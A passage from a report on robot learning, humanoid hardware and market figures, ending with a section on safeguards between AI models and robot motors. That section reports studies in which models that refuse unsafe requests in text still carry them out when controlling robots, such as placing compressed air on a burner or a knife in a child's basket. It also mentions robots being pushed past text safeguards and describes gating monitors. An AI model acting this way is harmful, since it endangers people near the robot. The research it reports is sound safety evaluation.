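One remedy is to collect demonstrations in the states where the policy goes wrong. In DAgger, proposed by Ross and colleagues, the policy runs, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the developers retrain it on the old and new data together. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ now measured in the states the policy itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when a hand drifts slightly off course, but when coffee spills it can be as large as the number of steps left in the task,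 and the bound is then no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training.

More recent theory gives more favourable results for language than for robots. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with logarithmic loss, the growth in error with task length can become linear or disappear. Among other conditions, the network must be able to represent the expert's behaviour and, for the best result, the total reward at stake must not rise with the length of the task. Text suits this kind of analysis because a language model chooses from a finite list of words and word parts, so it can often match the human choice exactly.

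A motor command is usually a continuous number, and a policy will almost never match the expert's command exactly. If every difference counts as a mistake, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the classic bound is useless, so researchers have to track the size of the errors instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this size can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look easy to control, while for discrete choices the growth is at most polynomial. In unstable systems, such as a humanoid balancing on two legs, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

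These proofs describe the worst case, and typical results may be much better. Foster and colleagues also trained policies to control a simulated walking robot with continuous commands, and performance didn't get worse as the walk got longer.

The classic bound suggests why action chunks help. A robot that makes 1,000 movements in chunks of 20 makes 50 decisions. At one error per 1,000 decisions, the bound is 2.5 bad chunks out of 50. The real figure is probably higher, because a chunk is harder to get right than a single movement and its later movements rely on old images. In experiments, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* found that chunks of four or eight actions reduced the growth of errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines chunks with demonstrations that deliberately stray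 from the expert's usual path, so the policy also learns to return to it.

### How large is the data gap?

Covering more states takes more demonstrations, and robot demonstrations are scarce. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of robot video and motor commands recorded together held about one year of data. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

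That last step is rhetorical, because the rate of data collection isn't fixed. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. But a robot would learn little about pouring coffee from recordings of package sorting, so hours of data alone are a poor measure of progress.

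The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in data or time. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the largest language models. By Goldberg's measure, the model's 100,000 years of reading are 25,000 times the child's four years. Both figures can be right because a second of vision contains far more raw data than a second of reading. Neither measures how much data a robot would need, and a VLA doesn't start from nothing.

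*The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the real shortage is of well-recorded experience, meaning data that links what a robot sensed and did to the result. A failed grasp can be valuable if the recording shows why it failed, while a thousand successes recorded without the forces involved may add little. This is plausible, but Haddadin and colleagues run a facility that produces such recordings, and the paper presents its curves of robots improving with better data as a hypothesis, without experimental results.

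Goldberg proposes putting robots to useful work before they are general-purpose. Conventional engineering would make them reliable enough for a narrow job, such as sorting packages, and the data from that job would help them learn similar ones. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but he accepts the other side's main point. He expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, though he doubts that the public and investors will wait that long.

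### What each source of data leaves out

Developers have four main ways to get more data, and none of them records everything that matters in physical work.

| Source | Main cost | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and a skilled operator for every hour of data | Camera images and exact joint positions | Most of what a person's own hand would feel |
| Simulation | Expert work to build each scene, then computing time | Everything in the simulated scene, including contact forces | Real friction and the way real materials bend and stick |
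| Human video | Little for existing video; camera equipment and staff for new video | How people move and what happens to the objects | Motor commands, forces, touch and exact positions in depth |
| Learning on the robot | Robot time, damage, and often a person to reset the scene | The real results of the robot's own actions, including its mistakes | Whatever its sensors can't measure |

Teleoperation gives the cleanest match between images and movements, but it is slow. Operators typically repeat a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, according to the roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted in Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Holson guesses from published videos that robots trained this way are accurate to one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel but not to fit a plug into a socket.

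Video is far more plentiful than robot data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of the data gap he describes. But exact finger movements in three dimensions are hard to recover from a flat image, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. Figure and Tesla were more optimistic in 2025, when both announced plans to train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. Figure argued that a humanoid's viewpoint and joints are similar enough to a person's for the skills to transfer.

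### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks thinks those plans will fail. His argument, published in September 2025, starts from the three great successes of learning from raw data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he points out, engineers already knew how to capture the signal and which parts of it mattered. Telephone engineers had learned which parts of the speech signal a listener needs long before anyone trained a network on recordings. But people have never learned to store, transmit or replay touch. Brooks concludes that video leaves out the information that dexterity depends on.

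Brooks illustrates how much people rely on touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.

The experiment supports a weaker claim than Brooks needs. The woman did eventually light the match, so fingertip touch made her faster but wasn't necessary. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with full sensation, advantages that a robot trained on video lacks.

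Recording touch is also becoming less rare. Brooks describes an MIT device that uses a person's hand movements to control a robot hand fitted with touch sensors. Another MIT group, led by Daniela Rus, has volunteers cook while sensors measure their gaze, muscle movements and fingertip pressure, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Brooks's argument against learning from video alone doesn't apply to learning from data like this, though he thinks such work is a long way from capturing what a hand feels.

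Rus was on the optimistic side of a public debate in May 2025 on whether data will "solve" robotics. She argued that nobody can write down the physics of a task like folding laundry, so robots have to learn it from experience. Her colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. He reported that as its training data grew to cover more tasks, it began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had previously programmed by hand. If that holds generally, more data would also reduce the harm from covariate shift, because a policy that can recover from an error can still complete the task. However, MIT CSAIL gives no success rates, so the evidence for this improvement is an expert's impression.

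On the other side, Aude Billard objected that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary without limit, and Leslie Kaelbling objected that systems without an underlying model may work until they suddenly fail. The two sides were closer than the question suggests. Tedrake also wants sensors for force and touch, and he said that solving robotics may take decades. The most confident forecast came from outside the debate, from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that humanoid developers train on. Scientific American quotes him calling it a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Brooks, whose company sells warehouse robots on wheels, expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

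Figure's home trials in 2026 tested chores such as folding towels, which is Holson's example of a task that needs little sense of touch, so they don't settle the argument. Lighting a match or hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out would test Brooks's claim better.

### Programs that produce demonstrations

The newest answer to the shortage is to have frontier models make the demonstrations. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI coding agents build 25 simulations of physical work, from welding to pouring wine. Three frontier models then controlled the simulated robots and completed none of the 25 test tasks. On an easier set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 32%.

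Aggarwal and Welleck had more success when the model wrote a program to do the work. They tried this on two tasks that used two robot arms and a gift box. The first task was to take off the lid, and the second was to open the box and move a particular block to a tray.

1. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each task. The programs could read the exact position of every object and the contact forces from the simulator, but they could act only through ordinary robot commands.
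2. The programs ran from 2,048 different starting positions and succeeded in 96.7% of them.
3. Aggarwal and Welleck kept 1,000 successful runs as demonstrations and used them to train π0.5, the VLA from Galbot's tests. It received only three camera views and the robot's readings of its own joints.

The success rate of π0.5 rose from 0% to 53%, and it reached 55% with object positions, appearances and physics not used in training. Opus 5.5 had the same success rate when it controlled the arms step by step, but it took about 29 minutes per task, compared with about two for π0.5. The simulator also paused the scene while Opus was computing, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue.

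Using a program to generate demonstrations saves considerable human work. If each demonstration took two minutes, a person would need about 33 hours to record 1,000 of them, plus the time to put the lid back on the box after each one. A program can also start from thousands of positions that a person would not set up by hand. In principle, it could also provide the corrections that DAgger needs, although a program that depends on exact positions may fail in the unusual states that a policy reaches.

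The drop from 96.7% to 53% shows that much of the skill didn't carry over. The programs had every object's position, while π0.5 had to work out positions from images. π0.5 also learned only from successful runs, which probably contained few examples of recovering from a bad grasp. Two tasks with the same box are a narrow basis for general claims about physical skill.

### Why success in simulation doesn't settle the real case

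Aggarwal and Welleck did not test the policy on a real robot, and policies often perform worse on real robots than in simulation. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. Goldberg notes that simulated training works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects, which depends on tiny changes in contact, shape and friction that engineers can hardly measure.

A cup of coffee shows how little it takes. Two fingers that press on a cup of mass $m$ from opposite sides, each with force $N$, can hold it only if

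$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is gravity. For a cup of 300 grams and a simulated $\mu$ of 0.6, each finger needs about 2.5 newtons, so a policy may learn to press with 3. If the real cup is slightly wet and $\mu$ is only 0.4, the fingers need 3.7 newtons and the cup slips. These numbers are only illustrative, but the simulated images could look perfect in both cases.

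Simulators also contain errors. An AI agent assigned to break the simulations in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In the football simulation, for example, pushing the ball into the turf made it shoot out at high speed without the robot touching it. A policy that learns by trial and error may learn to rely on such a defect and then fail on a real pitch. The coding agents repaired the defects they found and checked some of the physics against real measurements, such as how fast a wine bottle empties.

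Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested the gap directly in *SimEX* by having a real two-armed robot put plates in a box, fold a towel, and scan and stow two objects. A method that had practised only in simulation succeeded in 2 of 30 trials. Their method, SimEX, succeeded in 26 of 30 after about ten minutes of practice on the real robot per task.

SimEX starts with a rough simulator and corrects it using the robot's real attempts. A coding agent builds a simulation from a photo of the workspace and develops a set of robot skills in it. The real robot then makes one attempt. The agent replays this attempt in simulation and adjusts the simulator until it reproduces what went wrong. The agent then writes several possible repairs, tests them in the corrected simulator and picks one for the next real attempt. Five real attempts were enough, even though the skills hardly worked at first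 when Hu and colleagues transferred them between simulators for the scanning tasks.

The simulation-only method in this comparison was not a VLA, so its score of 2 in 30 doesn't predict how π0.5 would do with a real gift box. Ten trials per task on one type of robot are also too few for a precise success rate. But the difference between 2 and 26 successes is too large to be chance, and it suggests that a little real practice can make up for a simulator's faults. That practice still required a working robot and a person to put the plates and towel back after every attempt.

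## What do bodies, batteries and factories limit?

Better AI does not make a motor stronger or a battery last longer. A robot with a perfect plan for carrying coffee still needs joints strong enough to hold its arm out and enough energy to cross the room. A company that wanted to sell a million such robots would also need the parts to build them and customers with work for them.

Experts disagree about how much the body matters. In *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, published in *Science Robotics* in August 2026, Jonathan Hurst argues that AI can act on the world only through a robot's physical properties, such as friction and inertia, and that no software can make up for the wrong ones. Hurst works for and partly owns Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. In 2025, *Scientific American* blamed the scarcity of general-purpose robots on a lack of physical intuition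 rather than on hardware.

The limits depend on the task. If a robot struggles with a task even when a person controls it, as NEO did in its early press trial, better AI alone probably won't be enough.

### Motors, gears and heat

An actuator is the device that moves a joint, typically an electric motor with a gearbox. To hold a mass $m$ at a horizontal distance $d$ from the joint, it must supply a torque, or turning force, of

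$$\tau = mgd$$

A five-kilogram box held 60 centimetres in front of the shoulder requires about 29 newton-metres, before counting the weight of the arm. Electric motors spin fast but turn weakly, so the gearbox trades speed for torque. With a gear ratio of $N$, and ignoring friction,

$$\tau_{\text{joint}} = N\,\tau_{\text{motor}} \qquad J_{\text{joint}} = N^2 J_{\text{motor}}$$

where $J$ is inertia, the resistance to a change in speed. At a ratio of 50, the motor needs only 0.6 newton-metres to hold the box. But if someone bumps the arm, the motor's inertia feels 2,500 times as large. A stiff arm like this is good at following an exact path, and Hurst notes that industrial robots already beat people at spot welding and machining. It is much less suited to assembling parts or walking on rough ground, where contact comes slightly earlier or later than planned.

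A joint's compliance is how much it gives under a push. Software can't fully replace it, because the force of a foot hitting the floor can peak within a few milliseconds, while a whole-body controller running at 50 Hz updates only every 20 milliseconds. Hurst therefore wants feet that absorb the impact at the heel, and gears with so little friction that a push on the leg turns the motor. Lower gear ratios also help, but they require stronger motors. He expects new designs to provide much more torque for their weight.

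Stronger motors also have to get rid of heat. Torque is roughly proportional to the electric current $I$, and the heat produced in the motor's windings, which have resistance $R$, is

$$P_{\text{heat}} = I^2R \propto \tau^2$$

Doubling the load on a motor quadruples the heat it produces, even if nothing moves. This is how a motor could overheat in the tests by Leet and colleagues while the robot was only holding its arms out until the model responded.

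Standing causes the same problem. If a robot carries 60 kilograms above its knees and bends them so that the weight acts 10 centimetres from the joints, the knees must together supply 59 newton-metres of torque. If straighter knees reduce that distance to 2 centimetres, they supply only 12 newton-metres and produce one twenty-fifth of the heat. Hurst expects future humanoids to keep their knees nearly straight most of the time to save energy.

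A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much but tends to be only about four times as strong, because strength grows with the cross-section of its parts. A backflip by a small, light humanoid is therefore weak evidence of what a full-size one could do.

### Hands that can feel and survive

Motors strong enough to grip firmly are hard to fit inside fingers. Hurst predicts that designers will put them in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with tendons, as in a human arm. Space is tight there too, so the motors will need high gear ratios, which prevent a push on the finger from turning the motor. The robot then can't easily tell from the motor how hard it is squeezing a paper cup.

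A spring between the motor and the finger solves part of this problem. The force follows from how far the spring stretches:

$$F = k\,\Delta x$$

If the spring has a stiffness $k$ of 2,000 newtons per metre, a stretch of one millimetre means a pull of two newtons. The spring also softens knocks. But it measures only the total pull on the finger, so the robot still needs sensors in its fingertips to detect where the cup is touching and whether it has begun to slip.

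The tendons wear out, and Hurst expects owners to replace them regularly, like the soles of shoes. A better model could learn to use an imperfect hand more skilfully, but it would not stop the tendons from fraying.

### How long can a humanoid run?

Running time is the energy in the battery divided by the power the robot draws. A larger battery adds weight, which the motors must also carry. If power is proportional to total mass,

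$$t = \frac{e\,m_b}{p\,(m_0 + m_b)}$$

where $m_b$ is the mass of the battery, $e$ the energy it stores per kilogram, $m_0$ the mass of the rest of the robot and $p$ the power drawn per kilogram. Take a 60-kilogram robot that draws six watts per kilogram and a battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, all round numbers chosen for illustration. A 10-kilogram battery holds 2,000 watt-hours and the robot draws 420 watts, so it runs for about 4.8 hours. Doubling the battery gives 8.3 hours, not 9.6. A ten-hour shift would require almost 26 kilograms of battery.

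Factories can avoid such heavy batteries by swapping smaller ones during the shift. The Walker S2 robot, made by the Chinese company UBTECH, swaps its own battery, according to Scientific American. If a robot must charge for two hours after every five hours of work, the factory needs 1.4 robots to keep one working at all times. Swapping reduces that number to nearly one, but it requires spare batteries and a charging station. A two-legged robot must also reach the station or sit down before its power runs out.

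### What 99.9% reliability means

A robot that succeeds at 99.9% of its actions sounds dependable. But if each action succeeds with probability $q$, and failures are independent, the chance of completing $n$ actions without an error is

$$P = q^n$$

If a robot performs each action correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 actions without an error is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so nearly two out of three jobs of that length include at least one error. To complete 99% of such jobs without an error, the robot could fail only about once in 100,000 actions.

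Recovery from errors changes the result a lot. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, 90% of the jobs end with no errors left unrepaired. Better AI can help with recovery, and Astra recovered from more than half of its failed actions. But better AI can't help much with errors that are hard to undo, such as spilling coffee on a carpet.

A person may also have to deal with each remaining error. If a robot loads 72 parts an hour and succeeds with 99.9% of them, it stops about every 14 hours. If each failure takes ten minutes to sort out, one person could in theory look after about 80 robots. At 99% success, the robot stops about every 83 minutes, and one person could look after about eight.

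### What happened in real workplaces

The rate of 72 parts an hour comes from a BMW car factory in Spartanburg, in the United States, where a Figure 02 humanoid positioned sheet-metal parts for welding in 2025. Interia's Polish article *BMW pokazało nowych pracowników. Nie biorą urlopu i nie chodzą na przerwy* gives BMW's figures: ten-hour weekday shifts over ten months, more than 90,000 parts and nearly 1,250 hours of work.

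Those hours equal 125 full shifts, or 25 working weeks, while ten months contain about 43. The robot therefore worked less than 60% of the hours it would have worked on full shifts throughout the period. BMW may have started with shorter shifts or closed the line for some weeks, so this percentage doesn't measure uptime. The figures also don't show how often a person had to step in.

The robot did only this one task, in an area that BMW had prepared for it. The Czech Centrum.cz article *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that carmakers rarely publish the times that people and humanoids take for the same job, so the trial is better evidence of the robot's endurance than of its speed. The article adds that a different part or an unexpected position is enough to make a humanoid slow down or stop, and it lists cooling, battery life and working near people without barriers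 as unsolved problems.

Most other factory trials were small. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that carmakers had single-digit or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) found that most real-world projects at the end of 2025 were still small trials, and that subsidies, investments and supplier relationships drove most of them. It concludes that combining autonomy, a return on investment and the ability to do several tasks is difficult for humanoids. BMW's trial fits this pattern because its robot worked for months but did only one task.

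Some public demonstrations depended heavily on people. NEO's demonstration was remote-controlled, and rented humanoids often come with an operator. Liu and He, in *China's humanoid robots have captivated the world*, describe a rental platform in China launched by the robot maker AgiBot. It charges from 3,500 yuan (about $517) a day for a robot and an operator who helps control and program it, and it took more than 5,500 orders in three months. One rental owner called today's humanoids "oversized toys" because they can't work on their own.

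These cases aren't enough to work out what share of robot work is teleoperated overall. An operator may steer every movement or just start a dance routine that runs by itself, and an audience can't easily see the difference. Interact Analysis expects most deployments to remain semi-autonomous in the near future, with teleoperation or fixed rules for some tasks.

### How many humanoids are there?

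Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 range from 7,000 to over 20,000. Four are from the market research firms Interact Analysis, Omdia (Shanghai government, *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend*, 2026), IDC (CGTN, *IDC report*, 2026; Yeniçağ, *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*) and Counterpoint Research (2026). Others are from the IFR (The Straits Times), Smart Analytics Global (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026) and Chinese industry groups (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

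| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | Sold worldwide for industrial and professional service use | 7,000 | – |
| Omdia | Shipped worldwide | 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint | Shipped worldwide | about 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipped worldwide | about 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Interact Analysis | Made worldwide | over 20,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipped worldwide | – | 19,100 |
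| Chinese industry reports | Shipped by China | 14,400 | over 40,000 |

Counterpoint forecasts 50,000 humanoids for 2026, growth of 210%, which implies about 16,000 for 2025. Another reported figure for 2025, about 12,800 from China, is consistent with this if China made about 80% of the world's humanoids.

Some of the other differences come from counting robots at different stages. The Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to China Economic Net. The 9% gap between the first and last figures is too small to explain a threefold difference between estimates, so definitions probably matter more. IDC counts about 5,200 AgiBot humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300 of them were full-size. The IFR leaves out consumer and military robots, and its total is lower than the combined shipments of AgiBot and Unitree.

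China's industry ministry expects the country to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Global Times reports that, according to a ministry official, China made more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, at least 60% more than IDC's worldwide total for the same period. But *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) quotes the same official as saying that production had exceeded 40,000 "by the end of June", which could mean all humanoids made up to then. That reading would remove much of the disagreement, because IDC's totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 43,000, most of them Chinese. However, an industry group also reported 40,000 shipments, clearly for the first half alone, and did not disclose how it counted them.

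If China made 40,000 in the first half, it needs to make another 60,000 in the second to reach the target, an increase of 50%. If it made about 24,000, it needs to make another 76,000, more than three times its first-half output.

### What do buyers use them for?

Few of these robots do the work of a paid employee. Interact Analysis estimates that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025, or around 2,000, went into real-world use. Buyers used most of the rest for research, data collection and entertainment.

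The balance was shifting in the first half of 2026, but sources differ on how far. Counterpoint Research still attributes over 60% of shipments to entertainment, data production and research, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. By that count, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global found over 70% in "industrial and commercial" use. Some of the gap may arise because a robot rented for a trade fair could count as commercial in one survey and as entertainment in the other.

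Where humanoid robots are made and sold is less disputed. Estimates suggest that Chinese companies make over 95% of them. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a lower figure because, according to Yeniçağ, it measures the share bought by customers in China. Fortune (2026) reports that makers in Japan and the United States are struggling to find industrial buyers.

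### Could factories make many more?

Actuators are the component most likely to hold back a rapid expansion, because every robot needs so many of them. If a humanoid has 30 powered joints, 100,000 humanoids need three million actuators, each with its own motor and usually precision gears and bearings. Hands need more small motors, as well as replacement tendons. Robots also need batteries and computer chips, but car and electronics makers already buy these in large numbers.

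This limit is more serious in some countries than in others. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China, and reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid contains no American components. Robot makers outside China may therefore face high costs, or a shortage of robot joints if governments restrict trade in them.

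A lack of customers may limit Chinese makers more than a lack of parts. By the end of 2025, UBTECH could build over 6,000 humanoids a year, but it sold only 1,079 full-size ones that year. Some of that capacity was new, so the comparison exaggerates the surplus. The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025) says the Chinese government warned in late 2025 that more than 150 manufacturers risked flooding the market with near-identical products. 444's *Marketing vs. valóság* (2026), a Hungarian article citing Reuters, says Chinese regulators were reportedly restricting humanoid makers' stock market listings because they feared the gap between expectations and sales would cause bankruptcies.

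### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts for 2026 already differ by a factor of two, and forecasts for later years cover different things. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports the longest-range forecast here, from the research firm Berg Insight.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | over 50,000 | – | – |
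| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 500,000 | – |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | – |
| IDC | – | 750,000 | – |
| Interact Analysis, real-world uses only | – | – | over 700,000 by 2035 |
| Berg Insight | – | – | 26 million a year by 2040 |

If shipments start at $N_0$ and grow by a fraction $g$ each year, they reach

$$N_t = N_0(1+g)^t$$

after $t$ years. Bank of America's forecast requires growth of about 91% a year from 2026 to 2030, and Smart Analytics Global's about 70%. Both are far below the recent rate, since Counterpoint found that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. But it is much easier to quadruple a few thousand robots, sold mostly to researchers and entertainers, than several hundred thousand that have to earn their keep.

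Forecasters have also been too cautious. In April 2026, IDC predicted in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* that shipments would reach just over 510,000 in 2030. Within months, it raised that forecast by half. The research firm TrendForce predicted in I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* that Chinese output would nearly double in 2026, but first-half counts suggest that it will grow much more.

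The fast forecasts will come true only if prices keep falling and factory and service trials turn into large orders, which Counterpoint expects to begin in late 2026. IDC reports that the average price dropped from $37,000 to $29,600, though a shift towards smaller models would lower the average even if production became no cheaper. Government support also matters. In June 2026, Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) reported a Chinese campaign to put humanoids into routine use in a range of workplaces by the end of the year. Interact Analysis considers state support the main reason for China's rapid expansion in 2025.

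The slow forecast assumes that subsidies and curiosity can't replace customers who profit from the robots. Interact Analysis doesn't expect large-scale commercial use until after 2032, and then only if robots work reliably without help, they pay for themselves and regulation becomes clearer. Demand from entertainment may not last until then. Owners who rent out robots told Liu and He that prices were already falling as the novelty wore off.

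Whether robots pay for themselves is the hardest of these conditions to judge. A robot that takes three times as long as a person to do the same work saves at most a third of that person's wage per shift, minus the pay of anyone who watches it. In a study cited by Centrum.cz, a consultancy predicts that humanoids will pay for themselves within a year in labour-intensive factories once their price falls to about 1.3 million Czech koruna, around 40% less than the cheapest systems cost today. But Centrum.cz notes that no one has publicly documented such savings on a production line.

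Renault plans to have ten humanoid robots at work by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027. This will be an early test, but a weaker one than an order from an independent customer, because Renault owns a stake in the company that makes the robots.

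## What safeguards do developers put between an AI model and a robot's motors?

A robot that can clear a table can also put a knife within a child's reach. Suppose that someone tells a kitchen robot to "clear the table" while a sharp knife lies on it and a four-year-old stands beside it. Developers can place four kinds of safeguard between that instruction and the motors:

- Trained refusals make the model decline harmful requests. "Clear the table" is harmless, so the model should accept it.
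- A check on meaning judges whether a planned action is sensible in this scene. It should block a path that takes the knife past the child's face.
- Fixed limits cap the robot's force, speed and working area, whatever the model requests.
- A stop outside the model halts the robot when a person presses a button or a sensor trips.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. If three layers miss hazards with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and the misses are independent, the chance that a hazard gets past all of them is

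$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

If three layers each miss one hazard in ten, and their misses are independent, a hazard gets past all three one time in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same camera, and a bowl hides the knife in one scene out of 20, at least one hazard in 20 gets through, however good the layers are otherwise. This is the main reason for having some safeguards that don't depend on recognising the knife.

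### Do refusals learned in chat carry over?

Developers train and test refusals almost entirely in chat and other virtual settings. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when they control a robot. They gave seven frontier models the same five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver into a toaster, and varied only how the models received and answered them.

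| What the model had to do | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Explain the task to a user in text | 73% |
| Write a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program for the robot | 25% |
| Choose gripper positions from camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Choose joint angles from camera images | 19% |

These tests used a simulated robot, but results on a real one were similar. Six models that chose gripper positions refused 18% of 612 trials on the real robot. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials there. Three models that chose joint angles did somewhat better, refusing 41% of 252 trials.

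Failure to recognise the objects in the images can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because supplying a list of the objects made no difference. With that list, the models refused in text to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples, but they never refused while controlling the simulated robot. In the real trials, the models complied with the burner task 174 times without mentioning pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cited these hazards in text.

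The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. One of the five was to stab a doll, which injures nobody. On that task, two Claude models complied with every text request from a user, while the models as a group refused about half of the simulated trials with gripper control. Each task also had only one wording. Sun and colleagues note that models may refuse more often when a request looks like a test, so refusals could be even rarer in ordinary use.

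For the robot at the table, the timing of the refusals matters more than their number. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after a task had begun, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first image. A model that has accepted the instruction "clear the table" may therefore not reconsider when the child comes closer. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that researchers have also got robots to act against their models' text safeguards.

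### Checking what an action means

Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what things are or mean, rather than because of force or speed. Gently placing a knife in a toy basket is a semantic hazard because, although the movement is harmless, a child could find the knife.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave GPT-6 Astra three tasks on a small real arm: putting the knife in the basket, vitamins in a children's snack bowl, and chocolate on a cat's platter. Astra attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. It failed every knife trial, but only because it handled the knife badly.

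Grover then showed Astra the images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. Astra declined all 15 times and accepted all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison, so it could clearly recognize the hazards. But in the robot's control loop, each call prompted Astra only for its next movement, and its only option for giving up was meant for impossible tasks. Astra mentioned the harm in three of 464 calls. It expressed caution in 44 sentences, 42 of which concerned its own movements, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade.

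A result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 80%, and Grover tested the question on recorded images, not as a way to stop a moving robot. All the instructions also named the dangerous destination. A single check before the robot moves would probably approve "Clear the table" because that instruction doesn't name a destination.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, repeat the check during the task. In their system, a separate model compares each proposal with the current camera images and a written safety policy, and returns a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The software lets the robot continue only if $s$ is above a threshold $\tau$. For the table, this would work as follows:

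1. The task gate reviews "clear the table" and approves it.
2. The main model proposes to carry the knife to the sink along the edge where the child is standing. The action gate rejects this, and the model has to plan another route.
3. The robot reaches the sink, but the child has followed and put a hand in it. The commit gate reviews the scene again before the gripper opens and blocks the release.

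Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real arm. They counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm. The table gives harm rates in simulation and the number of harmful runs on the real arm.

| Model controlling the arm | Simulation, without gates | Simulation, with gates | Real arm, without gates | Real arm, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
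| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The improvement in simulation is large. The harm rates of zero on the real arm are weaker evidence, because a robot that caused harm in 20% of runs would still complete 13 runs without harm about 5% of the time.

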